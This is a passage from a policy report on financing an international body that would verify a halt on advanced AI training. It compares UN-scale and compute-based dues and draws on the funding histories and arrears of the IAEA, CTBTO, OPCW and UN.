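On the unadjusted UN scale, the United States would owe 110 million dollars of the 500 million and China 100 million. Japan would owe 34.7 million, Germany 28.5 million and the United Kingdom 20 million. A state assessed at 5 per cent would owe 25 million, and the smallest payers would owe 5,000 dollars each. If the body copied the IAEA and charged the United States 25 per cent, the United States would owe 125 million dollars, almost exactly what it owes the IAEA for 2026 at the exchange rate used earlier.

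A new agency using this scale could bill its members as soon as it had a budget, because the General Assembly has already set the percentages through 2027 and governments have accepted them for other purposes.

States with few AI chips would have the same complaint as the IAEA's poorer members. Countries other than the United States and China would together pay 290 million dollars, or 58 per cent of the budget, to inspect data centres that are mostly in those two countries. Brazil, for instance, would pay 7.1 million dollars a year. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would owe nothing because it is not a UN member.

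### The same budget, billed by compute

Some organisations use a scale that fits their work better. Curl cites the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for shipping and charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which charges them according to their share of international trade. In both, the members with the most at stake pay the most. For an AI body, the obvious equivalent is each state's share of the world's AI compute.

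The newest figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. On that basis the United States would owe 360 million dollars a year, almost three times its IAEA bill. China would owe 50 million and all other countries 90 million. No state would need shielding, since those without AI chips would pay nothing.

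It is less clear that this would be fair. Curl's principle is that dues should follow the benefit a member receives, and a shipping nation benefits from safe seas in proportion to its fleet. Under a moratorium, compute instead reflects how much a country gives up. A country with 72 per cent of the chips gives up the most when training stops, and its government could reasonably ask why it should also pay 72 per cent of the bill. If superhuman AI is as dangerous as MIRI's researchers believe, every country benefits from the halt, including those with no data centres.

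The better argument for a compute scale is that a country with more chips makes the body spend more, because taps, cameras and inspectors go where the chips are. Its companies would also keep earning money from running existing models in the monitored buildings. But this argument applies only to the part of the budget that grows with the number of chips. Research into verification tools costs the same however many chips there are and whoever owns them.

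As a compromise, states could split the verification budget, as the IAEA splits its own. They would pay for equipment and inspection according to their compute, and for research on the UN scale. Under the assumptions used earlier for the reference budget, equipment and inspection would cost about $430 million a year on average and research about $70 million. The United States would owe $325 million and China $57 million.

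### What a ceiling does to a compute scale

Curl thinks an AI body would need to cap each member's dues, and MIRI's treaty draft would have its council set a cap. A cap would change dues based on the UN scale very little, because the largest shares are already near it, but it would change dues based on compute greatly.

Under the 25 per cent limit that UNIDO uses, the American bill would fall from 360 million dollars to 125 million, and the other countries would have to pay the remaining 375 million in proportion to their compute. China, with 10 of the remaining 28 percentage points of compute, would owe 134 million. That is above the limit, so the body would have to cap China at 125 million too. Countries that together hold 18 per cent of the world's AI compute would then have to pay the other 250 million.

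For these countries, the equivalent of the IAEA's coefficient would be 50 ÷ 18, or 2.78. A country with 2 per cent of the world's compute would pay 5.6 per cent of the budget. That is eight times as much per chip as the United States would pay, the opposite of what a compute scale is supposed to achieve.

| Annual bill, in millions of dollars | UN scale | Compute scale | Compute scale, 25% ceiling | Split budget |
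|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 110 | 360 | 125 | 325 |
| China | 100 | 50 | 125 | 57 |
| All other states | 290 | 90 | 250 | 118 |
| Share paid by the two largest | 42% | 82% | 50% | 76% |

A higher ceiling would move less of the American bill to countries with fewer chips, but any ceiling below 72 per cent would move some of it. At 50 per cent, the United States would pay 250 million, China 89 million and the rest 161 million, so every country except the United States would still pay 1.8 times its share.

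### Who counts the chips

Billing countries by how much compute they have would depend on a figure that some governments would prefer to keep secret, whereas the UN scale uses national income figures that governments already collect for other reasons.

A per-chip fee would give governments only a small financial incentive to hide chips. In the middle case, which assumes 20 million AI chips worldwide, a budget of $500 million comes to $25 per chip per year, less than 0.1% of the price of an H100. A government that left 100,000 chips off its declaration would save $2.5 million a year. But inspectors could not tell whether it was cutting its bill or training a model in secret, and a cluster of that size is large enough for a banned run. Inspectors need to treat such an omission as an emergency, so it would be foolish to reward it even slightly.

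China's declaration would be the most contentious. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat published figures for Chinese computing clusters as a minimum because so little is known about them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Declaring those chips would mean admitting that buyers had evaded American export controls. If China had 2 million of the world's 20 million chips and left out the smuggled ones, its bill would drop from 50 million dollars to about 35 million, and the American bill would rise by about 12 million, which would give Washington a financial reason to dispute the count as well as a military one.

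The WTO's measure is trade, which can be checked because the exporter and the importer each keep a record. This check also helps with chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch revealed a probable smuggling route, but it also shows that two official figures for the same goods can differ widely.

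Even honest governments would have to agree on what to count. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's October figures, notes that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. China's bill would therefore be about 25 million dollars if the body counted chips by owner, 50 million by computing power in the country, and 90 million by number of chips. The choice of definition would change the bill more than any plausible amount of cheating. Governments would also have to decide how to treat chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet. Epoch AI leaves these out of its smuggling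 estimates, and American rules generally allow the practice.

The body could count chips without relying on governments. According to 何, Epoch's method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, which leaves customs records that do not depend on the buyer's honesty. Billing from these records would give governments no reason to declare fewer chips than they have.

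Using an outside estimate would also avoid delay. A bill based on declarations would have to wait up to 120 days for them under MIRI's proposal. The body could start with the UN scale and correct the bills later, but the corrections would be large. After a first year on the UN scale, the United States would owe 610 million dollars in the second year to bring its total into line with its compute. China would owe nothing, and the other countries would be due a refund of 110 million dollars. No legislature is likely to approve that. If governments want a compute scale, they should agree on an outside estimate such as Epoch's before the halt starts.

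### What the largest payer could do with its share

A country that pays most of a budget can do a lot of damage if it stops paying. Carlson and Tilemann accuse the United States and China of bullying the IAEA with late payments, even though the two countries together pay less than half of its budget.

If an AI body lost its American dues, it would still have 390 million dollars a year under the UN scale, enough to pay for the 192 million dollars of inspections in the middle case and some equipment. It would have 140 million under the uncapped compute scale and 175 million with the split budget, neither of which would cover the inspections. The IAEA's only penalty, the loss of voting rights for members more than two years behind on dues, would come too late to matter in a two-year halt.

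The United States could also wreck the agreement by refusing to let inspectors into its data centres, but that would be a visible breach that a president would have to defend. Dues can go unpaid without any announcement because a budget bill is stuck in Congress.

A 72 per cent share would also cause disputes among members over the size of the budget. The United States would pay 72 cents of every additional dollar, so it would have even more reason than the Geneva Group had to insist on zero growth. MIRI's treaty draft gives members equal votes, which would make the disputes worse. Curl notes that CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member one vote regardless of what it pays, but no CERN member pays close to three quarters of the total.

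For a halt of only two years, the UN scale looks like the better choice. It is unfair to countries with few chips, but it is ready to use, it gives nobody a reason to hide chips, and the verification body could operate for a while without its largest payer. The unfairness is also limited, since $290 million a year split among about 190 countries is a modest sum for most of them.

Under MIRI's November 2025 agreement, only the United States and China would pay at first, so a ceiling on either country's share could not be below 50 per cent. If they split the reference budget in proportion to their UN shares, the United States would pay 262 million dollars and China 238 million, and either payment would cover the inspectors if the other country stopped paying. If they split it by compute, the United States would pay 439 million and China 61 million, and China's payment would cover less than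 a third of the inspectors' cost.

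## How the CTBTO built a monitoring network before its treaty took force

Every bill worked out so far is for an agreement already in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has billed states since 1996, although its treaty has not taken force, and has used the money to install 94 per cent of a worldwide monitoring network. Governments can therefore pay for verification before they ratify anything. But the network is still incomplete after nearly thirty years, and a halt in AI training might last two years.

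### A bill that comes with signing

The test ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day. It takes force only once 44 named states have ratified it. By August 2025, 35 of them had done so, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The United States and China were among the nine that had not. Article IV of the treaty (CTBTO 2023) requires the verification system to be able to do its job on the day the treaty takes force, so it had to be built beforehand, however quickly states ratified.

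On 19 November 1996 the treaty's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, which works under the CTBTO's name although the CTBTO does not formally exist yet. Paragraph 5 of the CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) requires all signatories to share the Commission's costs each year on the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for membership. It also lets the Commission build and run monitoring stations before the treaty takes force. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving its bill loses its vote until it pays.

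A state owes this money once it signs the treaty, even if its parliament has not ratified it. Parliament can still refuse to fund the payment in the budget, and the resolution's only penalty for not paying is the loss of the state's vote in the Commission. Article II of the treaty deducts what a state has paid the Commission from its later dues.

Funding began quickly. The Commission met in New York the day after the resolution. The CTBTO's first budget paper put the cost of that session at $140,400, which signatories were to share. Staff started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), less than six months after the treaty opened for signature.

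Some members disliked the terms. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, called the start disappointing and reported that Brazil objected to the cost. Bangladesh wanted the least developed states to pay nothing. Under the UN's current cap for such states, each would owe at most about $14,000 towards the CTBTO's 2026 budget.

The resolution also gave the Commission a trial of an international network, which seismologists advising the disarmament negotiators in Geneva had already begun. In a report to the second session of CTBTO, a working group proposed that the secretariat hire government agencies, scientific institutions or private companies to build new seismic stations.

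### A fund that waits for stations

A station on a remote island can take years to build, which makes it hard to fund through annual budgets. Money left over in the CTBTO's General Fund, which pays for ordinary work, eventually goes back to the members that have paid their dues. The signatories therefore created a Capital Investment Fund, which can keep unspent money for the next year if the Commission agrees. Under the CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2022), one part of the fund pays for everything from the site survey to certification, the check that a station meets the Commission's technical standards. The other part pays to replace equipment after that.

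The fund's share of every payment matches its share of the budget, so if the budget assigns it 18 per cent, it receives $18 of every $100 that a state pays. Late dues therefore delay funding for construction and salaries in the same proportion. To avoid spending money that may not come, the head of the secretariat holds back part of each budget, based on the share of dues that states paid over the previous three years. A working capital fund can lend money for construction in the meantime, but the borrower must repay it within the same financial year.

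A state can also build or upgrade a station itself and deduct the agreed cost from its dues, up to half of them in any year. A state that owes $4 million a year and spends $5 million on a station would pay $2 million less in each of the first two years and $1 million less in the third. The deductions start only after the Commission has certified the station, so the state has to cover the cost until then.

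From 1997 to 2025, the CTBTO's budgets came to $3,146 million, an average of $108 million a year without adjusting for inflation. About 80 per cent of that, or $2.5 billion, was for verification. Installing and upgrading stations cost $558 million, or 18 per cent of the total budget. The rest of the verification work, such as running the network, analysing its data and preparing for inspections, cost about three and a half times as much.

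The $558 million comes to about $1.9 million for each of the 301 installed stations. That includes upgrades but not anything host states spent themselves.

### Who pays to keep a station running

The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the sea, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect radioactive gas. The host states own and operate all of these facilities under the secretariat's authority.

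The Commission pays for the upkeep of most stations, including the 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously. For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request, it pays to bring the station up to standard and to authenticate and transmit the data, while the host pays for operation and maintenance. This makes sense where a station belongs to a national earthquake network that the government maintains anyway.

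Many poorer countries have no such network, and the CTBTO admits that they find upkeep a significant challenge. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for it. In 2025 two Indonesian auxiliary stations resumed operating, and stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilise them.

On average, though, the host-pays rule has reduced data delivery less than these cases suggest. According to the CTBTO, the auxiliary stations were delivering 84 per cent of the data they should at the end of 2024, compared with 88 per cent for the primary seismic stations and 85 per cent for the hydroacoustic ones.

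Most data-centre owners could easily afford to maintain monitoring equipment, so poverty would be less of a problem for AI verification than for the CTBTO. Neglect would be more serious, because when a network tap fails, inspectors can no longer monitor that building, whereas when a seismic station fails, others can still record an explosion from far away. An operator with something to hide could let its taps break, so the verification body should do the maintenance itself, even if it bills the owner.

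### Ten years to reach 60 per cent

The counts below come from the Congressional Research Service's 2016 congressional briefing *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, from The Washington Times (2007) and from the CTBTO. They are unevenly spaced in time and do not all measure the same thing. A station can exist for years before the Commission certifies it, which probably explains much of the jump between 2006 and 2007.

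| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Stations complete | about 193 of 321 | 60% |
| May 2007 | Stations that exist | 240 of about 320 | 75% |
| August 2016 | Certified stations and laboratories | 283 of 337 | 84% |
| June 2025 | Stations installed | 301 of 321 | 94% |
| December 2025 | Certified stations and laboratories | 307 of 337 | 91% |

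The Commission completed about 20 facilities a year in its first ten years, about eight a year over the next ten, and fewer than three a year between August 2016 and December 2025.

A shortage of money explains part of the early delay. In May 2007 the CTBTO warned that it could not finish the network unless the United States paid its arrears of $38 million. About 80 stations were missing at the time. At $1.9 million per station, the arrears would have paid for about 20 of them if every dollar had gone into construction, or about four if construction had received 18 per cent, its share over the whole period. The true number is probably in between, since construction must have taken a larger share in the early years. American arrears can therefore account for at most a quarter of the missing stations.

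Later budgets left little room to speed up. The 2012 budget was $117.4 million, which a CTBTO statement described as slightly below zero real growth "for yet another year" (Scoop, 2011). The budgets for 2025 and 2026 are both $139.3 million, only 19 per cent more than in 2012. The oldest stations have also begun to wear out. In 2025 the Commission certified one new station and worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at existing ones.

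Host governments are a more likely obstacle to the missing stations than money. Of the 20 stations not yet installed at the end of 2025, two were under construction, the Commission was negotiating contracts for five, and work on the other 13 had not started. At the average price, all 20 would cost about $37 million. Even at three times that price, to allow for difficult sites, the total would be $111 million, less than one year's budget. The Commission also had a cash surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and states took back about half of it.

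The secretariat credits "political agreements and successful outreach activities" for recent progress in countries where little had happened before. One station in China, which pays the second-largest share on the UN scale, was not certified until 2025. Fifty of the 89 host states have signed an agreement on how the Commission may work at their stations, covering matters such as customs and tax.

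Hosts can also cut off data, as Iran did in 2007 at the three stations that the Commission had built and connected there. Israel is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take force, and its representative has said that the timing of its ratification depends partly on completion of the verification system. Gaps in the network therefore help keep the treaty out of force, which leaves hosts under less pressure to close them.

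### American money for stations but not for inspectors

The United States owes dues because it has signed the treaty, but the administration of President George W. Bush opposed ratification. In 2002 the administration decided to withhold about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections, or about 3.5 per cent of annual US dues of around $23 million, because it doubted that the inspections would work. It kept paying for monitoring stations. In fiscal year 2005 it paid $19 million, most of which went to the network, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funds Rebound in Bush Budget* (2006).

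The treaty's status made this choice easier to defend, because the network already produces data but nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force. An administration that did not want the treaty therefore had little reason to pay for inspectors. American intelligence officials valued the stations because the CTBTO could put them in countries such as China and Iran, where the United States had no access.

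The inspection work continued despite the refusal. The Commission ran large rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, planned another in Namibia for 2026, and has a roster of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors. Under the current financial rules, the Commission divides each payment across the budget in fixed proportions, so a state that leaves out the money for one item underpays them all. The American deduction would therefore have slightly reduced the stations' funding too.

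Most of the arrears came from budget requests that fell short of U.S. dues. Six years of withheld inspection money accounts for less than $5 million of the $38 million. For 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million, citing general budget cuts. It meant to ask for more the next year but missed a deadline for revising its figures, according to The Washington Times. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Must Remedy Past U.S. Funding Shortfalls for Global Nuclear Test* reported that the administration requested $18 million for fiscal year 2008 against dues of $23.4 million.

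The United States lost its vote in 2007 under the Commission's one-year rule on arrears. The Congressional Research Service (2007) dates the loss to 1 January, though officials in Vienna told The Washington Times that it happened in May. In late 2006 a diplomat had told the Arms Control Association that the loss could come in 2008 or 2009, but the association's article cited the treaty's two-year rule, which will apply only once the treaty takes force.

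The United States then paid in instalments. It sent $10 million in June, which was not enough to restore its vote, and regained the vote with another $3.5 million around the start of October, according to the Congressional Research Service. It evidently lost the vote again that winter, because a payment of $23.8 million in February 2008 restored it. The Commission suspended the US vote again on 1 January 2009.

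Losing its vote seems to have mattered a little to the United States, which paid the $3.5 million that restored it. But most of the political appointees who dealt with the treaty appeared untroubled, and they pointed out that the country would receive the stations' data whether it paid or not. An official did mention that no American could work at the CTBTO until the arrears were paid. In 2011 the next administration promised $34.4 million on top of the dues. Arrears remain a problem, and by the end of 2025 members had paid only 84 per cent of that year's dollar dues, down from 95 per cent a year earlier.

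An AI body would have more to lose if members paid for only some of its work. Inspections would take $192 million of the $500 million reference budget, so if the United States refused to fund them, it would withhold about $42 million of its $110 million in annual dues. The United States would also have a stronger motive to refuse, since many of the inspections would be of American companies.

### What would carry over to a two-year halt

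If states attached a similar resolution to an AI agreement, they could send out bills on the UN scale within weeks and have staff at work within six months, without waiting for ratification. This would pay for the preparations that MIRI's funding clauses leave out. The one-year limit on arrears would also suit a short halt better than the IAEA's two-year limit, because a state that ignored its first bill would lose its vote about halfway through.

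An AI body would need different financial rules from the CTBTO's. The CTBTO's Capital Investment Fund holds money for stations that are behind schedule, whereas an AI body would have to spend early. A working capital fund that lends only within the year could not cover the reference budget's first-year shortfall of $308 million.

Credits for national work would cover little of the cost during a two-year halt. If the United States fitted taps in its own data centres in the first year, it could deduct at most half of its dues, or $55 million, in the second. At the middle case's $97 per chip, this would cover about 570,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the American total if the country has 72 per cent of the world's 20 million. Taps certified in the second year would earn a credit only after the halt had ended.

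The CTBTO's speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI monitoring network could grow. Its negotiators allowed at least two years for the build-out by ruling out entry into force before September 1998. After that, entry into force kept being delayed, so the build-out had no deadline. Data centres also have roads, power and fast connections, which many CTBTO sites lack.

Even so, the 400 sites in the middle case would take 20 years at 20 sites a year, so an AI body would have to work ten times as fast to finish by the end of the halt. It would spend $476 million on equipment in its first year, almost as much as the CTBTO budgeted for installing and upgrading stations over 29 years.

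Access would be harder to speed up. Taps have to go inside the buildings they monitor, and owners don't have to let technicians in until an agreement takes effect. Before then, a preparatory commission could pay for research, train inspectors, stockpile taps and run trials at sites whose owners volunteer.

That work is cheap enough to start early. Spread over two years, the middle case's $140 million research budget would cost the United States about $15 million a year on the UN scale and China about $14 million. Both amounts are well below the $23.4 million that the United States owed the CTBTO in 2007. If governments set up the commission two years before a halt, it would also have time to train engineers. Milton could count only about 15 working full time in the field.

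## What happens when the largest payers withhold their dues

The CTBTO spent much of the 2000s waiting for overdue American dues. The IAEA, the OPCW and the UN were also waiting for American dues in 2025 and 2026. None of these organisations closed, but the UN abolished thousands of posts and the OPCW announced a pause in its operations. The usual defences, such as taking away a debtor's vote or drawing on a reserve, gave the organisations more time at best. An AI verification body would need stronger defences, because if dues arrived a year late, half of a two-year halt would already be over.

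### Cash until mid-August

In May 2026, when members reviewed the IAEA's accounts for 2025, its unpaid dues stood at 124.2 million euros, nearly a third of one year's total. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented but did not name the debtors. They did not include EU members, who had all paid by the previous November, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). Only the United States and China have annual dues close to the unpaid amount.

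In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told its board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid their dues, including some of the largest payers, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

The agency kept operating through August. In September Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing, although the agency's roughly 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year, were at work. They pointed out that uncertainty about funding does harm even when the money eventually comes, because the agency has to reschedule or drop planned work.

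Grossi had raised the same alarm in September 2023. Members then owed more than 200 million euros, 44 per cent of them were in arrears, and he expected to run out of money for salaries and lighting within a month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He got through that month partly because the American ambassador let him use some money "in a creative way". The 2023 debt was larger than the latest one, but many members had yet to pay that year's bill in September. The latest shortfall of 124.2 million is worse because it remained after the year had ended. In 2023 Grossi could recall only one similar scare, in 1995, but he warned members again in 2025 and 2026.

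The UN was also due to run out of money in mid-August 2026. Its regular budget pays for its headquarters and political work, and members pay for peacekeeping separately. Regular-budget arrears rose from 760 million dollars at the end of 2024 to 1.59 billion on 1 December 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. By 30 April 2026 the United States owed 2.04 billion dollars to the regular budget, China 429 million and Japan 152 million, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The United States owed another 2.25 billion for peacekeeping, and China 870 million.

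By the end of April, most of the other members, 106 in all, had paid their regular dues in full, the highest number by that date in two decades. Eleven had sent money before the UN issued its bills. The UN still had only enough cash to last until mid-August, because prompt payment by smaller contributors can't make up for one member that owes 22 per cent of the dues.

The UN saved money by doing less. Its members cut the 2026 regular budget by 15 per cent and abolished about 2,900 posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Peacekeeping missions also began cutting spending by 15 per cent.

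The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025. It paid 160 million dollars in February 2026, after the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse". In August it told Congress that it planned to pay 850 million more, including 725 million for the regular budget, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). The 725 million is almost exactly 22 per cent of the 3.3 billion dollars the UN billed for 2026, so it would cover one year's US dues and leave about 1.3 billion dollars of the April debt.

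### A pause for the chemical weapons inspectors

OPCW members adopted its budget for 2026 and 2027 on 25 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Almost exactly a year later, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told them that a quarter of the 83 million euros for 2026 was missing. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributed the shortfall largely to the United States. Dallafior wrote in an email to staff that the OPCW's largest payer had not yet paid its 2026 dues in full.

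The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ordered every branch of its secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while managers assessed the situation and revised their plans for 2027, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported a possible halt from 1 January in *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

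Sputnik put the OPCW's missing dues at about 20 million euros. A year earlier, the State Department had listed US dues to the OPCW at 20.7 million dollars, or about 18 million euros. The shortfall is slightly more than one year of US dues, so other members probably owe something as well.

The pause could stop work in Syria, where the OPCW is helping to destroy banned munitions. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad has been clearing up what remains of his chemical weapons programme, and that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Syria's government is cooperating after years of deception, but the inspectors may not be able to afford to go. An AI inspectorate could lose a similar opportunity if a government opened its data centres when the inspectorate had run out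 of money.

### China pays, but late

By 9 August 2026, 95 states had paid their CTBTO dues for the year in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid part, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States, whose share would be about 31 million dollars at 22 per cent, was on neither list.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, publishes enough detail to show how the two largest payers differ. China owed it about 103 million dollars for 2026 and had paid nothing by 31 May, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). By 31 August the FAO had received about 80 million of that. It had received none of the 116 million dollars that the United States owed for 2026, and the United States also owed 157 million from earlier years. (The FAO bills partly in euros, converted here at 1.15 dollars.)

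China seems to pay late, whereas the United States has gone whole years without paying. It is unclear from China's payment record whether it delays on purpose or has a slow budget process, but the effect on a new organisation would be much the same. If the organisation had to buy most of its equipment in its first six months, dues that arrived in the eighth month would be little help.

### How American dues get stuck in Washington

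American dues pass through several stages, and each can delay or reduce them. Congress typically considers twelve spending bills a year, including one for the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2026). That bill has usually funded the dues through two accounts, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains.

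The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, and Congress often hasn't passed its spending bills by then. For fiscal 2026, its negotiators reached agreement only in January, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026). IAEA dues are payable on 1 January or 30 days after the invoice arrives, whichever is later. Congressional delay alone can therefore cause the first weeks of American arrears.

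Congress also attaches conditions. Its 2026 spending act froze 10 per cent of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reported progress on matters such as open audits and whistleblower protection. A 1994 law caps the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent, but the UN bills the United States for 26.15 per cent, so a small debt builds up in years when Congress leaves the cap in place. On the 5.3 billion dollars of peacekeeping bills issued for 2025/26 by the end of April, the difference is about 61 million dollars, which explains little of a debt of 2.25 billion. The cap matters more as a precedent, because an AI body using an uncapped compute scale would bill the United States for 72 per cent of its budget, almost three times the share that Congress accepts for peacekeeping.

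Once Congress has approved the money, the executive branch decides who gets it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally provided lump sums for UN bodies and left administrations to divide them, often with little consultation.

The president can also ask Congress to rescind, or cancel, spending it has already approved. For fiscal 2025 Congress approved $1,543 million for dues and then rescinded $202 million. On 28 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to rescind another $521 million and withheld that money in the meantime. A 1974 law gives Congress 45 days to consider such a request, but the fiscal year had only 33 days left, so the money could expire without a vote.

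The State Department had 854 million dollars left, including 33 million carried over from the previous year. According to its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), it had already paid out 447 million and planned to pay 312 million more. It would keep the last 96 million for the following year, while paying none of the 270 million it still owed to the UN's regular budget. A shortage of money can't explain that decision, because the 96 million would have covered more than a third of the UN debt.

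The department had paid the UN 327 million dollars earlier in that fiscal year, presumably before Trump took office in January 2025.

Supporters of the policy argue that the United States pays too much for too little influence. Schaefer (2026), in testimony to the House of Representatives, put the American bill for the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets at about 2.2 billion dollars for 2026, more than the combined payments of 184 other countries. The smallest payers each owe less than 40,000 dollars and have the same vote in the General Assembly. In April 2026 the US administration reportedly told other members that it would pay a significant part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and cut more senior posts.

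This kind of bargaining would be more dangerous at an AI verification body. A government could offer to pay if inspectors visited its companies less often or accepted cheaper taps at certain sites. The larger the government's share of the budget, the harder it would be for the body to refuse.

### Which bodies kept their American money

The State Department's plan shows which organisations an unsympathetic administration was still willing to fund. It lists the dues unpaid as of September 2025 and the share the department meant to pay before the fiscal year ended.

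| Organisation | Still owed, in millions of dollars | Share the department planned to pay |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 269.6 | 0% |
| FAO | 117.6 | 66% |
| NATO | 81.9 | 100% |
| Organization of American States | 35.2 | 50% |
| IAEA | 33.3 | 100% |
| WTO | 28.5 | 100% |
| OPCW | 20.7 | 100% |
| 21 smaller bodies | 51.2 | 100% |

The subject of each body's work explains the pattern better than its size. The bodies that lost money deal with general diplomacy, farming and development, while those that kept it deal with security, trade, or technical standards such as postal rules and radio frequencies. Size doesn't explain the difference, since NATO received everything and the smaller Organization of American States received half. An AI verification body would belong with the IAEA, and on the UN scale its American bill would be about the same size as the IAEA's.

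The table makes American funding look safer than it was, because it leaves out bodies that the administration had already stopped funding. American budget documents listed 74 international organisations in 2024, an estimated 31 in 2025 and 25 in the request for 2026, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. The total funding fell from 4.0 billion dollars to 1.0 billion.

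*From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson 2026), the same think tank's study of fiscal 2025, shows that obscurity did not protect organizations from losing American money. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which fights a parasitic fish called the sea lamprey, kept its American money at about the usual level, but many equally little-known bodies did not. The commission has an advantage because Americans who fish for a living would notice at once if it stopped work. An inspectorate in Chinese data centres would have no such constituency in Congress, although the intelligence agencies might speak up for it, as they did for the CTBTO's stations.

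Even the favoured bodies had secure funding for only about a year. The OPCW was due to receive everything it was still owed for fiscal 2025, but by November 2026 it was pausing operations for lack of American money. That October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported limits on money for two agencies that the State Department had said directly advanced American national security. Congress had passed the 2026 spending act months earlier, so slow appropriations were no longer the problem.

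A two-year halt would span three US fiscal years unless it began on 1 October. Congress would have to appropriate the funding, and the executive branch release it, three times, possibly with a change of administration in between.

### Taking away a debtor's vote

Carlson and Tilemann believe that the threat of losing a vote after two years of arrears has so far deterred long defaults at the IAEA. The UN has a similar rule, which worked in the late 1990s, when the United States owed large sums and was in danger of losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress agreed to pay, but only in return for reforms, which led to a lower American share of the regular budget. Other members recovered the arrears but had to pay a larger share of later budgets.

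The two-year limit also seems to affect how much the United States owes now. At the end of April 2026 it owed the UN about $4.28 billion for the regular and peacekeeping budgets, 1.95 times its 2026 bill of $2.2 billion. Paying the promised $850 million would reduce the debt to about 1.6 years of dues, before any new bills. This is only a rough guide, because the UN's exact test uses the bills of the two preceding years, and the administration may have had other reasons to pay. Even if the limit did prompt the payment, it does not penalize a country for owing a year and a half of dues.

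Even the CTBTO's one-year limit would leave a large gap in a two-year AI halt. If the body sent out its bills on the first day of each year, a government could pay the first bill on the last permitted day and ignore the second, whose deadline would fall as the halt ended. It would keep its vote throughout the halt while paying only half of what it owed, a year late.

The severity of the penalty also depends on how much the vote matters. In a conference of 190 members with equal votes, the United States would lose only one of them and would keep its influence through diplomacy. Losing its vote would matter far more in the small council that Scher and colleagues propose, where the United States and China must agree on every budget. But suspending the US vote would leave China deciding alone, which neither the United States nor most other governments would accept, so the council would probably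 never enforce the rule.

### Reserves, gifts and interest

A working capital fund is a reserve that an organisation draws on while it waits for dues. In May 2026 the EU backed a plan to raise the IAEA's fund to one-twelfth of its regular budget, or one month's spending. Based on the 2026 budget, that would be 36.6 million euros, a third of the American dues. Members will not discuss the details until 2027.

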